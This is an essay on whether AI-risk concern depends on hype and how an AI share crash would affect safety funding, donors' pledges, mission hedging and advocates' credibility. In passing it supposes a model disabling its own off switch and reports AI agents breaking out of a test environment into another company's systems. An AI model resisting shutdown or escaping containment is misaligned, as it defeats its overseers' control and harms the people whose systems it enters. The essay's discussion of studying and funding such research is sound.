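People who say that concern about AI "depends on hype" may mean that the argument, its audience, or its funding depends on hype. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Concern about AI risk depends on hype if the argument for it works only with exaggerated claims about AI. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. By that definition, "this chatbot understands language" and "AGI will arrive by 2030" could both be hype. "A system that could outwit people would be hard to control" is different, because it does not describe what any system can do now or will do by a given year. It may be false, but showing that today's products fall short of their advertising would not refute it.

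Concern about AI risk depends on hype for its audience if people listen to the warnings mainly because they are excited about AI, and for its funding if donors, companies or governments would stop paying once expectations or share prices fell.

Suppose an investor whose AI shares have soared pays for a safety experiment. The researchers find that a model trained to finish its tasks disables its own off switch, and newspapers cover the result because AI is a popular topic. A year later the shares collapse, the investor stops paying and the newspapers stop covering the research. The funding and the coverage depended on hype, but the result is as sound as it was before the crash.

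The audience for concern about AI risk can also change without any new argument or product. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how, after an Anthropic researcher published a resignation post, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction. The debate was already years old. Funding can change even when concern doesn't. If OpenAI's shares lost value, the OpenAI Foundation would have less to give because it owns little else, even if its staff were as worried as ever.

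Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from answering different questions. The AI Now Institute and Karpf mostly ask what attracts attention and investment to AI, while Wiener and Russell ask whether the danger is real. Hype critics could be right that a crash would drive away that attention and investment, and Russell could still be right that the reasoning behind the concern was sound.

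### If 2030 becomes 2045

Suppose that in 2026 a foundation has $400 million for research on controlling very capable AI, which it expects to arrive in 2030. It plans to spend $100 million a year for four years. Then it changes its estimate to 2045.

Hype critics would say that the $100 million was a mistake from the start. According to net.wars' review of *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna want to move away from speculative risks and deal with harms such as the arrest of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police detained in front of his daughters in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a theft. On this view, the foundation should still fund testing of products already on sale but spend almost nothing on speculative work, whichever date it believes. A fifteen-year revision is one more reason to distrust the forecasters.

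Defenders of the argument would start from a rule in Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). The right time to start work on a problem depends on when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. If learning to control very capable AI takes ten years of research, work should have begun in 2020 if the AI arrives in 2030, but could start as late as 2035 if it arrives in 2045. If the research takes 25 years, the starting dates are 2005 and 2020, which have both passed. Nobody knows how long the research will take, so the safe choice is to work on it now.

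But this rule only covers when to start, and the foundation also has to decide how much to spend each year. Spread evenly over the nineteen years to 2045, $400 million comes to about $21 million a year, a cut of 79%. The foundation would have good reasons to cut by less, because early grants help train people who can do the later work, and an estimate of 2045 still leaves some chance of 2030. Its choice of projects would also change, from tests and safeguards that developers could use almost at once if four years were left, to doctoral students and basic theory that might take a decade to produce results if there were nineteen.

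So a funder can fully accept that the argument does not depend on dates and still deeply cut this year's budget. Researchers who lost their grants might wrongly conclude that the funder had stopped believing in the danger.

### Predictions for a period of disappointment

Neither camp has published a full set of predictions, but their premises imply the following.

| | Criti-hype argument | Argument without a date |
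|---|---|---|
| The case for concern | Collapses with the claims it borrowed | Stands, unless the failure shows that very capable AI is impossible or extremely remote |
| People who give warnings | Keep postponing the danger, or move to the next hyped technology | Give later dates but keep working on the problem |
| The public and officials | Stop listening, and distrust later warnings | May stop listening, but would be wrong to |
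| Research money | Leaves speculative risks, and ideally goes to present harms | May fall or be spread over more years, though the work is still worth funding |

A fall in attention or funding would not decide between the two views, since both allow for it. The dismissive remarks that White House officials made about the warnings after GPT-5 would not decide it either, because they are evidence about the audience. A more useful test is whether people who understand the argument stay concerned when their expected dates move back. If most of them drop the concern after a modest delay, hype was probably a large part of why they held it. If they give later dates and remain worried, the argument probably persuaded them on its merits. AI safety researchers are poor subjects for this test because they have careers to protect. Other AI researchers would be better, since they know the technology but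 do not work on its dangers for a living.

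## The view that a crash would cost the field its money and its standing

Researchers who remain convinced of the danger during a downturn in AI still need salaries and officials who will listen to them. In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that a crash in AI shares could threaten both. Many AI safety donors' wealth rises and falls with AI companies, so grants would shrink. People who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble.

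Todd was not sceptical about AI, and held roughly half of a personal share portfolio in AI companies. The argument starts from how often such shares fall. Nvidia lost more than half its value in 2018 and about 60% in 2022. Todd used the price of options, contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, to estimate that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of halving within a year. A reader used another property of the same options and estimated about 5%. If the risk stayed the same each year, the chance of a halving within five years would be slightly over 50% on Todd's estimate and under 25% on the reader's.

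AI would not have to fail for this to happen. To justify what companies were spending on AI chips, sales of AI software would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years and approach a trillion by 2030. Todd thought investors might sell if revenue merely failed to double in a year, even while the systems kept improving.

Diversifying would give donors limited protection, because other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably be falling when AI shares crashed. Donors' capital might halve. Todd expected a milder squeeze than the one in 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but feared that cuts would hurt morale, leading to quarrels and then to hostile press coverage that hurt morale further. The one consolation was that a crash might mean AI was arriving more slowly. This is part of the reasoning behind mission hedging, which means holding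 investments that gain value when a donor's money is most needed.

A slower decline could do similar harm. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, pointed out in a debate that the cost of the largest training run had grown roughly 300-fold in five years, from a few million dollars in 2020. After another such rise, a single run would cost $500 billion in 2030, which technology companies could not afford. If AI had not transformed the economy by then, Kokotajlo expected progress to taper off, and very powerful AI might take much longer. According to a later forum post that takes up both arguments, safety researchers would gain time just as they lost the credibility and political influence they needed to use it.

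### What the donors own

AI safety groups do some work that nobody else funds. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, which depends on grants from Coefficient Giving. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes that outside scrutiny of the leading companies is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the budget for this scrutiny depends on how much those companies are worth.

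Redwood is an imperfect example, because Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune comes mainly from Facebook. But that fortune is also exposed to AI, because Facebook's parent company, Meta, is one of the biggest builders of AI data centres. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Meta's shares were down 3.4% during a sell-off on 5 November 2026, while Nvidia's were down 8%. The couple were also early investors in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, the money depends on Anthropic's share price as much as before.

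Jaan Tallinn, the original donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, made a fortune from the internet telephone service Skype and later invested in Anthropic. For each year from 2020 to 2024, he pledged to give at least the value of 20,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether at that year's lowest price.

The OpenAI Foundation is less diversified than either. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values its 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. A news account of the foundation's tax filing put its wealth at $167 billion. OpenAI is not publicly traded, so no daily share price shows which figure is closer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, describes the company struggling in December to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after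 it had lowered the valuation it sought.

The largest sums are promises from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who say they will give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its late October 2026 estimate on the latest private share price. When Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November, the same pledge was worth $112 billion, although the founders had promised nothing more. The founders are not bound to pay, since Anthropic's stock market filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). They have also not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

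Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches shares that employees pledge to charity, at up to three for one. Canelakes cites an estimate that the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were together worth $156 billion when the stock stood at about $95. At the offer price the total would be about $136 billion. Little of the fund may reach AI safety groups, because Anthropic says it will continue its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving.

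Most of these donors can't yet protect themselves by selling, because they have agreed to a lock-up, a period after a company goes public when insiders may not sell. For most holders it lasts up to 180 days, to mid-May 2027, though it could end earlier, after Anthropic reports first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, though some of their shares could be released after about 180 days. An employee who feared a crash in December 2026 therefore had to bear most of the risk into the spring.

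### The falls of autumn 2026

Investors sold AI shares several times that autumn, for different reasons. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) attributes the sell-off on 14 September to AI executives' calls for slower development, which made investors doubt that spending on AI would last. Nvidia fell 3.4% and the chip maker Micron 5.3%, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost only 0.6%. The index set a record on 6 October.

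The sell-off on 5 November was much larger, with the Nasdaq down 5.2% by midday. Two days earlier, American voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that would limit the construction of data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also describes investors' worries about higher interest rates, scarce financing and the returns on AI spending. By 5 November, CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, had lost at least half their value in a month.

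On 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.4%, to 24,187, and technology shares in the S&P 500 lost more than 3.8%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) links the fall to reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target. Nvidia also had problems, including an expected delay to its quarterly report. The stall in OpenAI's revenue is close to the trigger Todd described, although it had lasted only two months at one company and Todd had in mind a year of weak sales across the industry.

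Anthropic's shares swung widely in their first weeks. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that they closed below the offer price on 24 November. By 4 December they were 45% above it. The last column below shows what the founders' $112 billion pledge would be worth at each price.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
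| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $112bn |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $150bn |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $131bn |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | $120bn |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | $118bn |
| 24 November, low | $75.61 | $102bn |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $111bn |
| 4 December | about $120 | $162bn |

The pledge gained about $60 billion on paper between the low of 24 November and 4 December, more than thirty times what Manifund expects the main AI safety funders to give in all of 2026. Its value is too volatile to be a sensible basis for a budget.

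Anthropic's shares also moved separately from those of other AI companies. On 23 November the Nasdaq jumped about 6% while Anthropic fell 1.4%, and on 4 December Anthropic was roughly flat while Nvidia dropped about 8%. Todd's assumption that donors' assets would fall together is therefore too strong for daily movements, at least when one AI company is taking customers from another. A few weeks of trading can't show whether the assumption would hold in a long crash.

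No AI safety funder appears to have announced a cut in response to these falls. This is only slightly reassuring, because funders seldom announce such decisions and may take months to revise a budget. The most optimistic public plans also predate the worst of the selling. In July, Berger said of Coefficient Giving, "We might grow a lot", and Manifund last updated its forecasts four days before the sell-off of 5 November.

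### What a halving does to a budget

Suppose a research group gets 60% of its $5 million budget, or $3 million, from donors whose wealth is all in AI companies. The donors own $300 million of shares and give away 10% of the shares' value each year. The group receives a tenth of the resulting $30 million in grants.

The shares then lose half their value. The donors now own $150 million and pay out $15 million. If they still give the group a tenth of that, it gets $1.5 million. The group's other $2 million is unchanged, so its budget falls 30% to $3.5 million. If each employee costs $200,000, the group can afford 17 people instead of 25.

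The percentage cut to a group's budget equals the share of the budget that comes from AI-linked donors multiplied by the percentage fall in those donors' assets. If the assets halve, a group that gets 20% of its budget from these donors loses 10% of its budget, and a group that gets 90% loses 45%. The 10% payout rate affects how many dollars the donors give, but it doesn't change the percentage cut as long as the rate stays fixed.

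Todd's point about other investments falling at the same time changes these results, especially for the group that looks safest. The right-hand half of the table shows the results if all the group's other income drops by a fifth.

| Budget from AI-linked donors | Budget after AI-linked assets halve | Cut | Budget if other income also falls 20% | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4.5m | 10% | $3.7m | 26% |
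| 60% | $3.5m | 30% | $3.1m | 38% |
| 90% | $2.75m | 45% | $2.65m | 47% |

When other income falls too, the cut more than doubles for the least dependent group but barely changes for the most dependent group. Having many donors helps only if their wealth comes from different sources.

The same arithmetic applies to AI philanthropy as a whole. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion in philanthropic assets between them. A 10% payout would produce $37 billion a year for all causes, or $18.5 billion if the assets halved. Ransohoff also calculated that annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out a larger share. TNW points out that an estimate that can rise so much can also fall.

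Real donors rarely give a fixed percentage of their assets. The donors in the example could keep paying $30 million by giving away 20% of their remaining assets, and the group would lose no funding that year. They could also panic and give less than $15 million. The group's loss therefore depends largely on donors' payout rules and on whether they treat the fall in their assets as temporary.

### Would there still be more money than in 2025?

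AI valuations have risen so much that they could halve and still leave donors richer than they recently were. The Anthropic founders' pledge was worth about $162 billion on 4 December 2026. Half of that is $81 billion, about what the pledge was worth in late October. Anthropic itself raised money at a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, and its offer price fourteen months later valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

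Grants could also halve and still exceed their 2025 level. Half of Manifund's $1.85 billion total for 2026 is $925 million, over 60% more than in 2025. TNW reports that the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. That is less than 1% of its $130 billion stake, and would be about 1.5% if the stake halved. The foundation could therefore lose much of its wealth without having to cut its grants, provided it can sell some shares or borrow against them.

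This is a good reply to anyone who expects a crash to return AI safety research to poverty, but it is less comforting for people whose jobs began with the boom. If a group grows from 10 staff to 25 with 2026 money, a cut to 17 still leaves it larger than in 2025, but eight people have lost their jobs. The group may also have signed a lease, started experiments that take years and turned down other funders. The harm from a crash depends on what organisations have come to rely on, so the faster they expand, the less it helps that total funding stays above an earlier level.

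Few groups can be relying on the Anthropic founders' money, since the founders can't yet sell their shares. A crash before they could sell would mostly cancel hoped-for growth, but it would do more immediate damage if organisations had already started hiring in anticipation. Some charities outside AI safety are preparing for a windfall. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment to supply many more of its recipients with mobile phones. But Pollard also quotes the head of an animal welfare charity, who says people in effective altruism, a movement of donors who try to do the most good per dollar, have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder.

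The share price could also fall by more than half, as CoreWeave's and Nebius's did within a month. Whatever the share price, the founders may revoke their pledge or choose other causes. Ten percent of half the pledge, valued at the offer price, would be $5.6 billion a year, compared with the little over $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014. Nobody knows what fraction of such a sum would go to AI safety.

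### How advocates could lose their audience

The other half of Todd's argument, that advocates would lose credibility, could come true even if donors stayed rich. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, develops this point in *Bubble Politics*, written after the release of GPT-5. People who work on policy for the most advanced AI earned their reputation by correctly predicting that it would progress faster than officials expected. To persuade those officials, they kept pointing to the most impressive test results and the largest investments. When share prices fall, officials may take that as proof that the whole story was exaggerated. They have kept old meeting notes and memos, so they can look up what each adviser promised.

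Leicht thinks this could happen while AI continues to advance, because investors have bet on futures that can't all come true. Some have paid for a few giant computing centres to serve the whole world, and others for separate national centres in many countries. Some expect the companies that build AI models to capture most of the profit, while others back firms that build products on those models. As it becomes clear which future is coming, the losing investments fail, and people outside the industry may see only that "the AI bubble" has burst.

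Such a fall is more likely to spread because AI companies depend on governments for permits, favourable rules and large orders. If officials grow sceptical and withdraw some of that help, investors have another reason to sell, and the lower prices make officials even more sceptical.

Safety policy is especially vulnerable to a crash because neither the left nor the right reliably supports it. In Leicht's account, many American conservatives dislike regulation, while many people on the left distrust the claim, which they associate with Silicon Valley, that AI will soon transform the world. To support rules against catastrophic risks, politicians have to accept both regulation and that claim, and a market crash would give each side another excuse to refuse. Populist campaigns against AI would also become more attractive, because politicians could dismiss expert advice about both its risks and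 its benefits.

If 2030 arrives without AGI, the field's opponents can quote everyone who named that year. Forecasters may reply that they gave only a probability or had since moved their dates back, but Leicht doubts that such qualifications reach the public. Companies that want fewer rules would have good reason to keep bringing up the failed forecasts.

Opponents already search advocates' old statements for embarrassing material. Olson reports that the former White House official Taylor Budowich revived a 2010 blog post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about whether an infant's death or an adult's is worse. Budowich did this in 2026, when AI shares were near their peak. A crash would give opponents more material, but they can attack advocates without one.

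### Have falling shares made politicians care less?

There is little evidence that legislatures lose urgency after a market fall. Leicht reports that policymakers were asking whether GPT-5 had flopped and what that meant for AI, but he offers no case in which legislators abandoned a bill because of share prices.

In November 2026 the influence ran mostly the other way, with investors selling after voters turned against data centres. The selling in September followed calls from AI executives to slow down. Safety advocates may therefore face an awkward trade-off. If their warnings persuaded politicians to restrict AI development, AI shares might fall, and the advocates would lose some of their own funding. Donors who hold AI shares therefore have a conflict of interest, since they have a financial reason to prefer the mildest restrictions.

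The voters' revolt also fits Leicht's prediction that hostility to AI would take a populist form, but Leicht expected a burst bubble to cause it, and no bubble had burst. Concern about electricity, water and local construction can survive a crash more easily than concern about superhuman machines, because a data centre next door is still there after investors lose confidence in AI. It is unclear whether that would help safety researchers. They might gain allies, but zoning disputes might also exhaust politicians' interest in AI.

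The November sell-off had more to do with elections, interest rates and building permits than with AI's progress. One fund manager told Reuters that AI would transform the world in the long run but that many AI shares were overpriced. An official who reads the news carefully would have no reason to think the technology had stalled. A crash can still slow AI, however, by making money and computing power harder to get. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028. Leicht expects a smaller effect on the leading developers because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing.

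This reply addresses the threat to advocates' reputations better than the threat to their budgets. A donor whose shares halve in value loses just as much whether the cause is higher interest rates or stalled AI progress. If AI keeps improving as share prices fall, safety groups lose money while the risks they study are still growing. Mission hedging also fails in that case, because the donor's investments have lost value but the danger has not fallen.

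Leicht advises people who have made bold public claims to keep quiet for a while after a crash and return when interest revives. Leicht thinks correcting the record in public mostly reminds officials of the original claim. Silence may be shrewd for an individual lobbyist, but it is risky for a whole field, because a serious accident could happen in the meantime and officials would then need advice from people who had stopped talking to them. Todd suggests being more careful beforehand, since people who exaggerate what AI will do in the next year or two make the case for safety seem to depend on those predictions.

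Advocates would have most trouble defending themselves after a crash caused by disappointing AI systems. Such disappointment played a small part in the fall of 4 December, because the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 contributed to the company's weak revenue. But some of OpenAI's rivals were doing well, and an official who wanted to know whether AI had stopped advancing could try their products.

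## The view that a slowdown would do little harm, or would help

A crash that cut safety groups' budgets might also slow AI down, and some people who worry about AI would welcome it for that reason. Researchers would have more time to learn how to control very capable systems. AI companies would be short of money, so they would lay off engineers and find it harder to resist regulation. Donors who own AI shares would become poorer, but they would also have fewer urgent projects to fund.

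These arguments depend on different kinds of downturn. A downturn would give safety researchers more time and make their work less urgent only if AI capability advanced more slowly. A fall in investment or share prices would be enough to weaken AI companies, and that could happen while AI was improving quickly.

### Extra years

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* rests on the premise that, in some realistic scenarios, AI will kill or disempower everyone unless something slows its development enough for alignment research to catch up. The essay is about deliberate restraint, but a slump would also provide extra years without a law or treaty, though nobody could choose when it began or ended.

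The gain could be large even if research funding fell. *What happens if we have another AI winter?* raises the possibility that a winter would simply delay AGI from 2030 to 2040. Counting from 2026, that would give researchers 14 years instead of four. If their budgets halved for the whole period, they would still do the equivalent of seven years' work at the 2026 pace. They would do less than four years' worth only if research averaged less than about 29% of that pace.

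This arithmetic treats every year of research as equally useful, which is doubtful. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several arguments against delay, including that safety work is probably better when people do it just before building the dangerous system. A commenter on the forum post *AI Summer Harvest* argues that researchers can't study some dangers until models are large enough to show them. If so, a ten-year delay starting in 2010 would have achieved very little. The objection is weaker now, because researchers can already study agents that break out of test environments.

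The same commenter worries about a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up during a halt and developers can suddenly use it when they resume. Progress would then be faster than before, and hundreds or thousands of groups might be able to train powerful systems instead of a handful of companies. A financial slump should produce less of an overhang than a legal ban on training because companies would also order fewer chips, but the data centres they had already built would remain.

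Extra time is also less useful to people who have lost their credibility, and that loss would hurt governance work more than technical research. An alignment researcher can run experiments while officials ridicule the field, but someone drafting a law on AI testing needs a legislator to sponsor it.

### Weaker companies

In April 2025 an activist who writes as Remmelt published a series of forum posts, *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, one of which calls a crash "our best bet for restricting AI". OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year at the time. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt expected a crash to distract the companies' executives, turn journalists against them and make the public angry about the wasted money. Campaigners could then win restrictions that the companies would have blocked in better times.

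Remmelt agrees with the pessimists that safety advocates would lose their audience. Many advocates took advisory posts inside institutions on the assumption that AI would soon be very powerful, and people would mock that assumption after a crash. So Remmelt wants donors to fund a movement outside AI safety, which could include artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and families targeted by deepfakes. Their complaints about AI do not depend on AI becoming superhuman.

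A movement like this might succeed and still do little about catastrophic risk. A rule that makes companies pay artists for training data would raise costs, but it would not require anyone to test whether a model accepts correction. Congress passed major financial laws after the crashes of 1929 and 2008, but those laws dealt with the practices that people blamed for the crashes. Laws passed after an AI crash might likewise protect investors and do nothing about the safety of models.

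Readers of Remmelt's post doubted that a crash would weaken AI developers for long. One expected richer companies to buy the failing ones, and people to keep using AI under whichever brand survived. Another pointed out that developers can cut spending on training quickly, while data centre owners need years of use to recover their costs. The owners would therefore bear most of the loss, and the developers would get cheap computing.

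Remmelt conceded this point and found it worrying. The chips would last at least three years, and researchers who no longer had to rush out products might use them to invent more efficient kinds of AI. Some laid-off engineers could join safety groups, which would also benefit from cheap computing. But those groups would have smaller budgets to hire with, and their pay is already low by industry standards. A reader of another forum post, *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, reported that much nonprofit safety work pays less than $120,000 a year and gave this as a reason for leaving the field.

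The votes against data centres in November 2026 suggest that campaigners don't need to wait for a crash. A crash might even help the companies politically, if it caused a recession and governments decided to rescue employers.

### Mission hedging

An anti-smoking charity might do more good by owning tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares rise and the charity has more money to fight it. The shares lose value if smoking declines, but the charity then needs less money. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran named this strategy mission hedging and gave the first formal model of it in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017).

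In the model, a foundation chooses its investments, and then an unpredictable event changes both the amount of harmful activity and the return on each investment. The foundation spends whatever it has left on reducing the harm. It gains from owning more of the harmful company if the company's shares do well when the harm increases, and if a dollar does more good when there is more harm to reduce.

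The second condition can hold for two reasons. Damage may accelerate, as when losing a species' last patch of habitat matters far more than losing the first. Or the good a remedy does may be proportional to the size of the problem. An advertisement that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps more people when there are more smokers. Even then, the foundation has to weigh the benefit against any return it gives up by choosing these shares over better investments.

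Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to AI and other causes in *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, and used climate change to show that a donor can do more good with less money. If the donor invests a $1 million endowment normally, it earns $50,000 whether warming is mild or severe. If the donor buys oil shares, it earns $10,000 under mild warming and $60,000 under severe warming. Each $1,000 donated buys 10 years of healthy life under mild warming and 100 under severe warming. If the two outcomes are equally likely, then on average the oil investor earns 30% less but buys 3,050 healthy years instead of 2,750.

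For AI, the donor would own shares in AI companies, and so would have more money if fast progress left little time for safety research, and less if slow progress left more time. On this view, the fall in donors' wealth that Todd feared is partly what a well-designed portfolio should produce.

### How much to hold

Roth Tran's result implies that a donor should own more of the harmful company than an ordinary investor would. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* points out that the result doesn't specify how much more. Standard portfolio theory gives an amount if the donor can describe the future as a set of possible states.

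Let p be the probability of a state, v the good a dollar does in it compared with other states, and W the donor's wealth in it. The donor chooses investments that maximise the sum of p × v × U(W) over all states. U(W) is the usefulness of wealth, which grows more slowly as wealth increases because a sensible donor funds the best projects first. Relative risk aversion, η (eta), measures how quickly this growth slows. If wealth doubles, the next dollar is half as useful when η is 1, and a quarter as useful when η is 2. Many people in effective altruism assume η is about 1, though 2 is also plausible.

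At fair prices, a contract that pays $1 in a given state costs p dollars, where p is the probability of that state. The donor should shift money between contracts until the last dollar spent on each does the same expected good. A contract for an unlikely state pays out less often but costs proportionally less, so the probabilities cancel. The donor then only has to make v × W^(−η) equal in every state, so wealth in each state should be proportional to v^(1/η).

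A donor with $100 million might think that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that a dollar does three times as much good under fast progress. If η is 1, the donor should have three times as much wealth under fast progress as under slow, or $150 million against $50 million. If η is 2, the ratio is the square root of 3, about 1.7, so the amounts are $127 million and $73 million. This hedge does as much expected good as an extra $14 million in the first case and $7 million in the second.

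The threefold difference is an assumption, and it could be too high. In *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* (2022), Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charity, defends the claim that a dollar is worth more under fast progress by comparing research to drawing ideas from an urn. If powerful AI is decades away, someone else will probably draw the crucial idea later, so paying for it now adds little. If AI is close, there may not be another chance to draw it. But if AI is too close, even unlimited money may not produce the idea in time, and a dollar could be worth less under fast progress.

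AI safety grants roughly tripled in 2026 while AI was advancing quickly, so the best projects already had more offers of funding from other donors.

### When shares fall and AI keeps advancing

Nobody sells fairly priced contracts on AI progress, so in practice donors have to use AI shares as a substitute, and these can crash while AI capabilities keep advancing. The forum post *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that donations are probably most needed if AGI goes badly, which is also when AI shares are likely to collapse.

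The table adds this state to the example, with η equal to 1. Shares are still equally likely to rise or fall, but half of the falls now happen during fast progress.

| State | Chance | Good done by a dollar | Wealth the donor would want | Wealth with the original hedge | Best result using AI shares alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, shares rise | 50% | 3 | $120m | $150m | $120m |
| Slow progress, shares fall | 25% | 1 | $40m | $50m | $80m |
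| Fast progress, shares fall | 25% | 3 | $120m | $50m | $80m |

The original hedge leaves the donor with $50 million in a state where they should have $120 million. This hedge is now worse than not hedging, because the hedged portfolio does only as much expected good as $97 million unhedged. The donor can reduce the loss by owning fewer AI shares, but even the best mix is worth only about $2 million more than not hedging.

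The safety groups' other donors would probably have lost money in the same crash, so a dollar might do more than three times as much good in the last state. If it did more than five times as much, a dollar would do more good on average after a fall in AI shares than after a rise. The donor should then own fewer AI shares than an investor who cared only about profit.

The usual reply is that AI shares mostly fall because AI is turning out to be less powerful than people expected. The forum post's author answers only by pointing to "the technical evidence", which is too vague to show how often shares fall for other reasons. They clearly sometimes do, as in the DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025 and the falls of November 2026.

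### How closely shares follow progress

Across dozens of industries over about 40 years, Dickens found an average correlation of 0.21 between an industry's revenue and its share returns, where 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they show no such pattern. The correlation dropped to 0.04 after Dickens removed the movements of the whole stock market. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI systems' benchmark scores, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Dickens guessed that the correlation would not exceed 0.5 even for a carefully chosen set of shares.

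*When to diversify?* (2022), by Jonathan Harris and Dickens, shows how to turn such figures into a yearly benefit by multiplying the correlation by the volatility of the shares and the volatility of the good a dollar does. Dickens estimated volatility at roughly 25% for a group of AI shares and 14% for AI progress. If the good a dollar does varies in proportion to AI progress, a correlation of 0.2 gives a benefit of 0.7 percentage points a year, and 0.5 gives about 1.8.

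A donor could often do better by borrowing to buy more of a diversified portfolio. Dickens was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not add to their AI holdings as a hedge, but thought hedging looked better for donors who can't borrow. All of this evidence predates ChatGPT. Investors now follow AI much more closely, so the correlation may have risen, but the DeepSeek sell-off is a reason not to assume it is close to 1.

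The case for hedging is weaker still when many donors hold the same shares, because they all become poorer if the shares crash and all become rich at once if the shares soar, so that each extra dollar does less good. Harris and Dickens therefore advise most donors to avoid assets that other effective altruism donors already own, though they think a donor who cares only about AI might reasonably keep 20% of a portfolio in AI shares. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* accepts mission hedging in principle but argues that the AI safety community has probably overdone it. The post adds that a boom enriches opponents of regulation, which makes political influence more expensive.

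### Owning the companies

Mission hedging also worsens the conflict of interest that donors with AI shares already have. Suppose a donor with $100 million of AI shares is deciding whether to spend $5 million on a campaign for limits on AI training. If the campaign succeeded and cut the value of the shares by 30%, the donor would lose $30 million. Promising the shares to charity does not remove the conflict, because a sincere donor can still think of the good that the $30 million would have done. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company has a similar conflict when judging whether its new model is safe to release.

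Donors can reduce the conflict by letting people who own no AI shares choose their grants. They could also hold a broad index fund, which gives them a smaller stake in AI but a weaker hedge. Moving the shares into a nonprofit, as Moskovitz and Tuna did with their Anthropic stake, keeps donors from profiting personally but gives the nonprofit the same interest in Anthropic's success.

Another worry is that buying the shares might help the companies grow. In the basic model, Roth Tran assumes that it does not, which is nearly true of large public companies. Harris and Dickens cite an estimate that an extra dollar invested in an average listed American company increases its size by about three cents. Hillebrandt warns that the assumption fails for start-ups, where an investor may provide money that nobody else would have. Some of the AI safety field's most valuable holdings began as early investments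 in Anthropic, so the estimate for public companies does not apply to them.

In the example where shares sometimes crash during fast progress, the best hedge was worth only 2% of the donor's wealth. That is a small benefit for taking on a conflict of interest if the donor funds campaigns or policy work. The conflict matters less for a donor who pays only for technical experiments, because those experiments rarely threaten AI companies' profits.

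### Money recovers faster than teams

The formula also assumes that money is equally easy to use whenever it arrives. A donor with $50 million under slow progress and $150 million under fast progress could triple grants almost immediately if AI sped up again, but a group that had shrunk to ten researchers could not find, train and manage twenty more in the same time. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* lists things new organisations need time for, including working out what to do, building trust among staff and earning legitimacy with outsiders.

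AI shares tend to pay best when AI is advancing fastest, so donations funded by those shares would arrive with little time left to use them. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* therefore argues that shareholders who plan to give to AI safety should sell and donate most of that money early. One reader objected that in a year donors will know more about which projects are good. Another replied that donors will learn faster if somebody pays for projects now.

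After a crash, charities would at least keep the money they had already received. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes a source who expects no repeat of the demands for repayment that followed FTX's collapse, because Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately.

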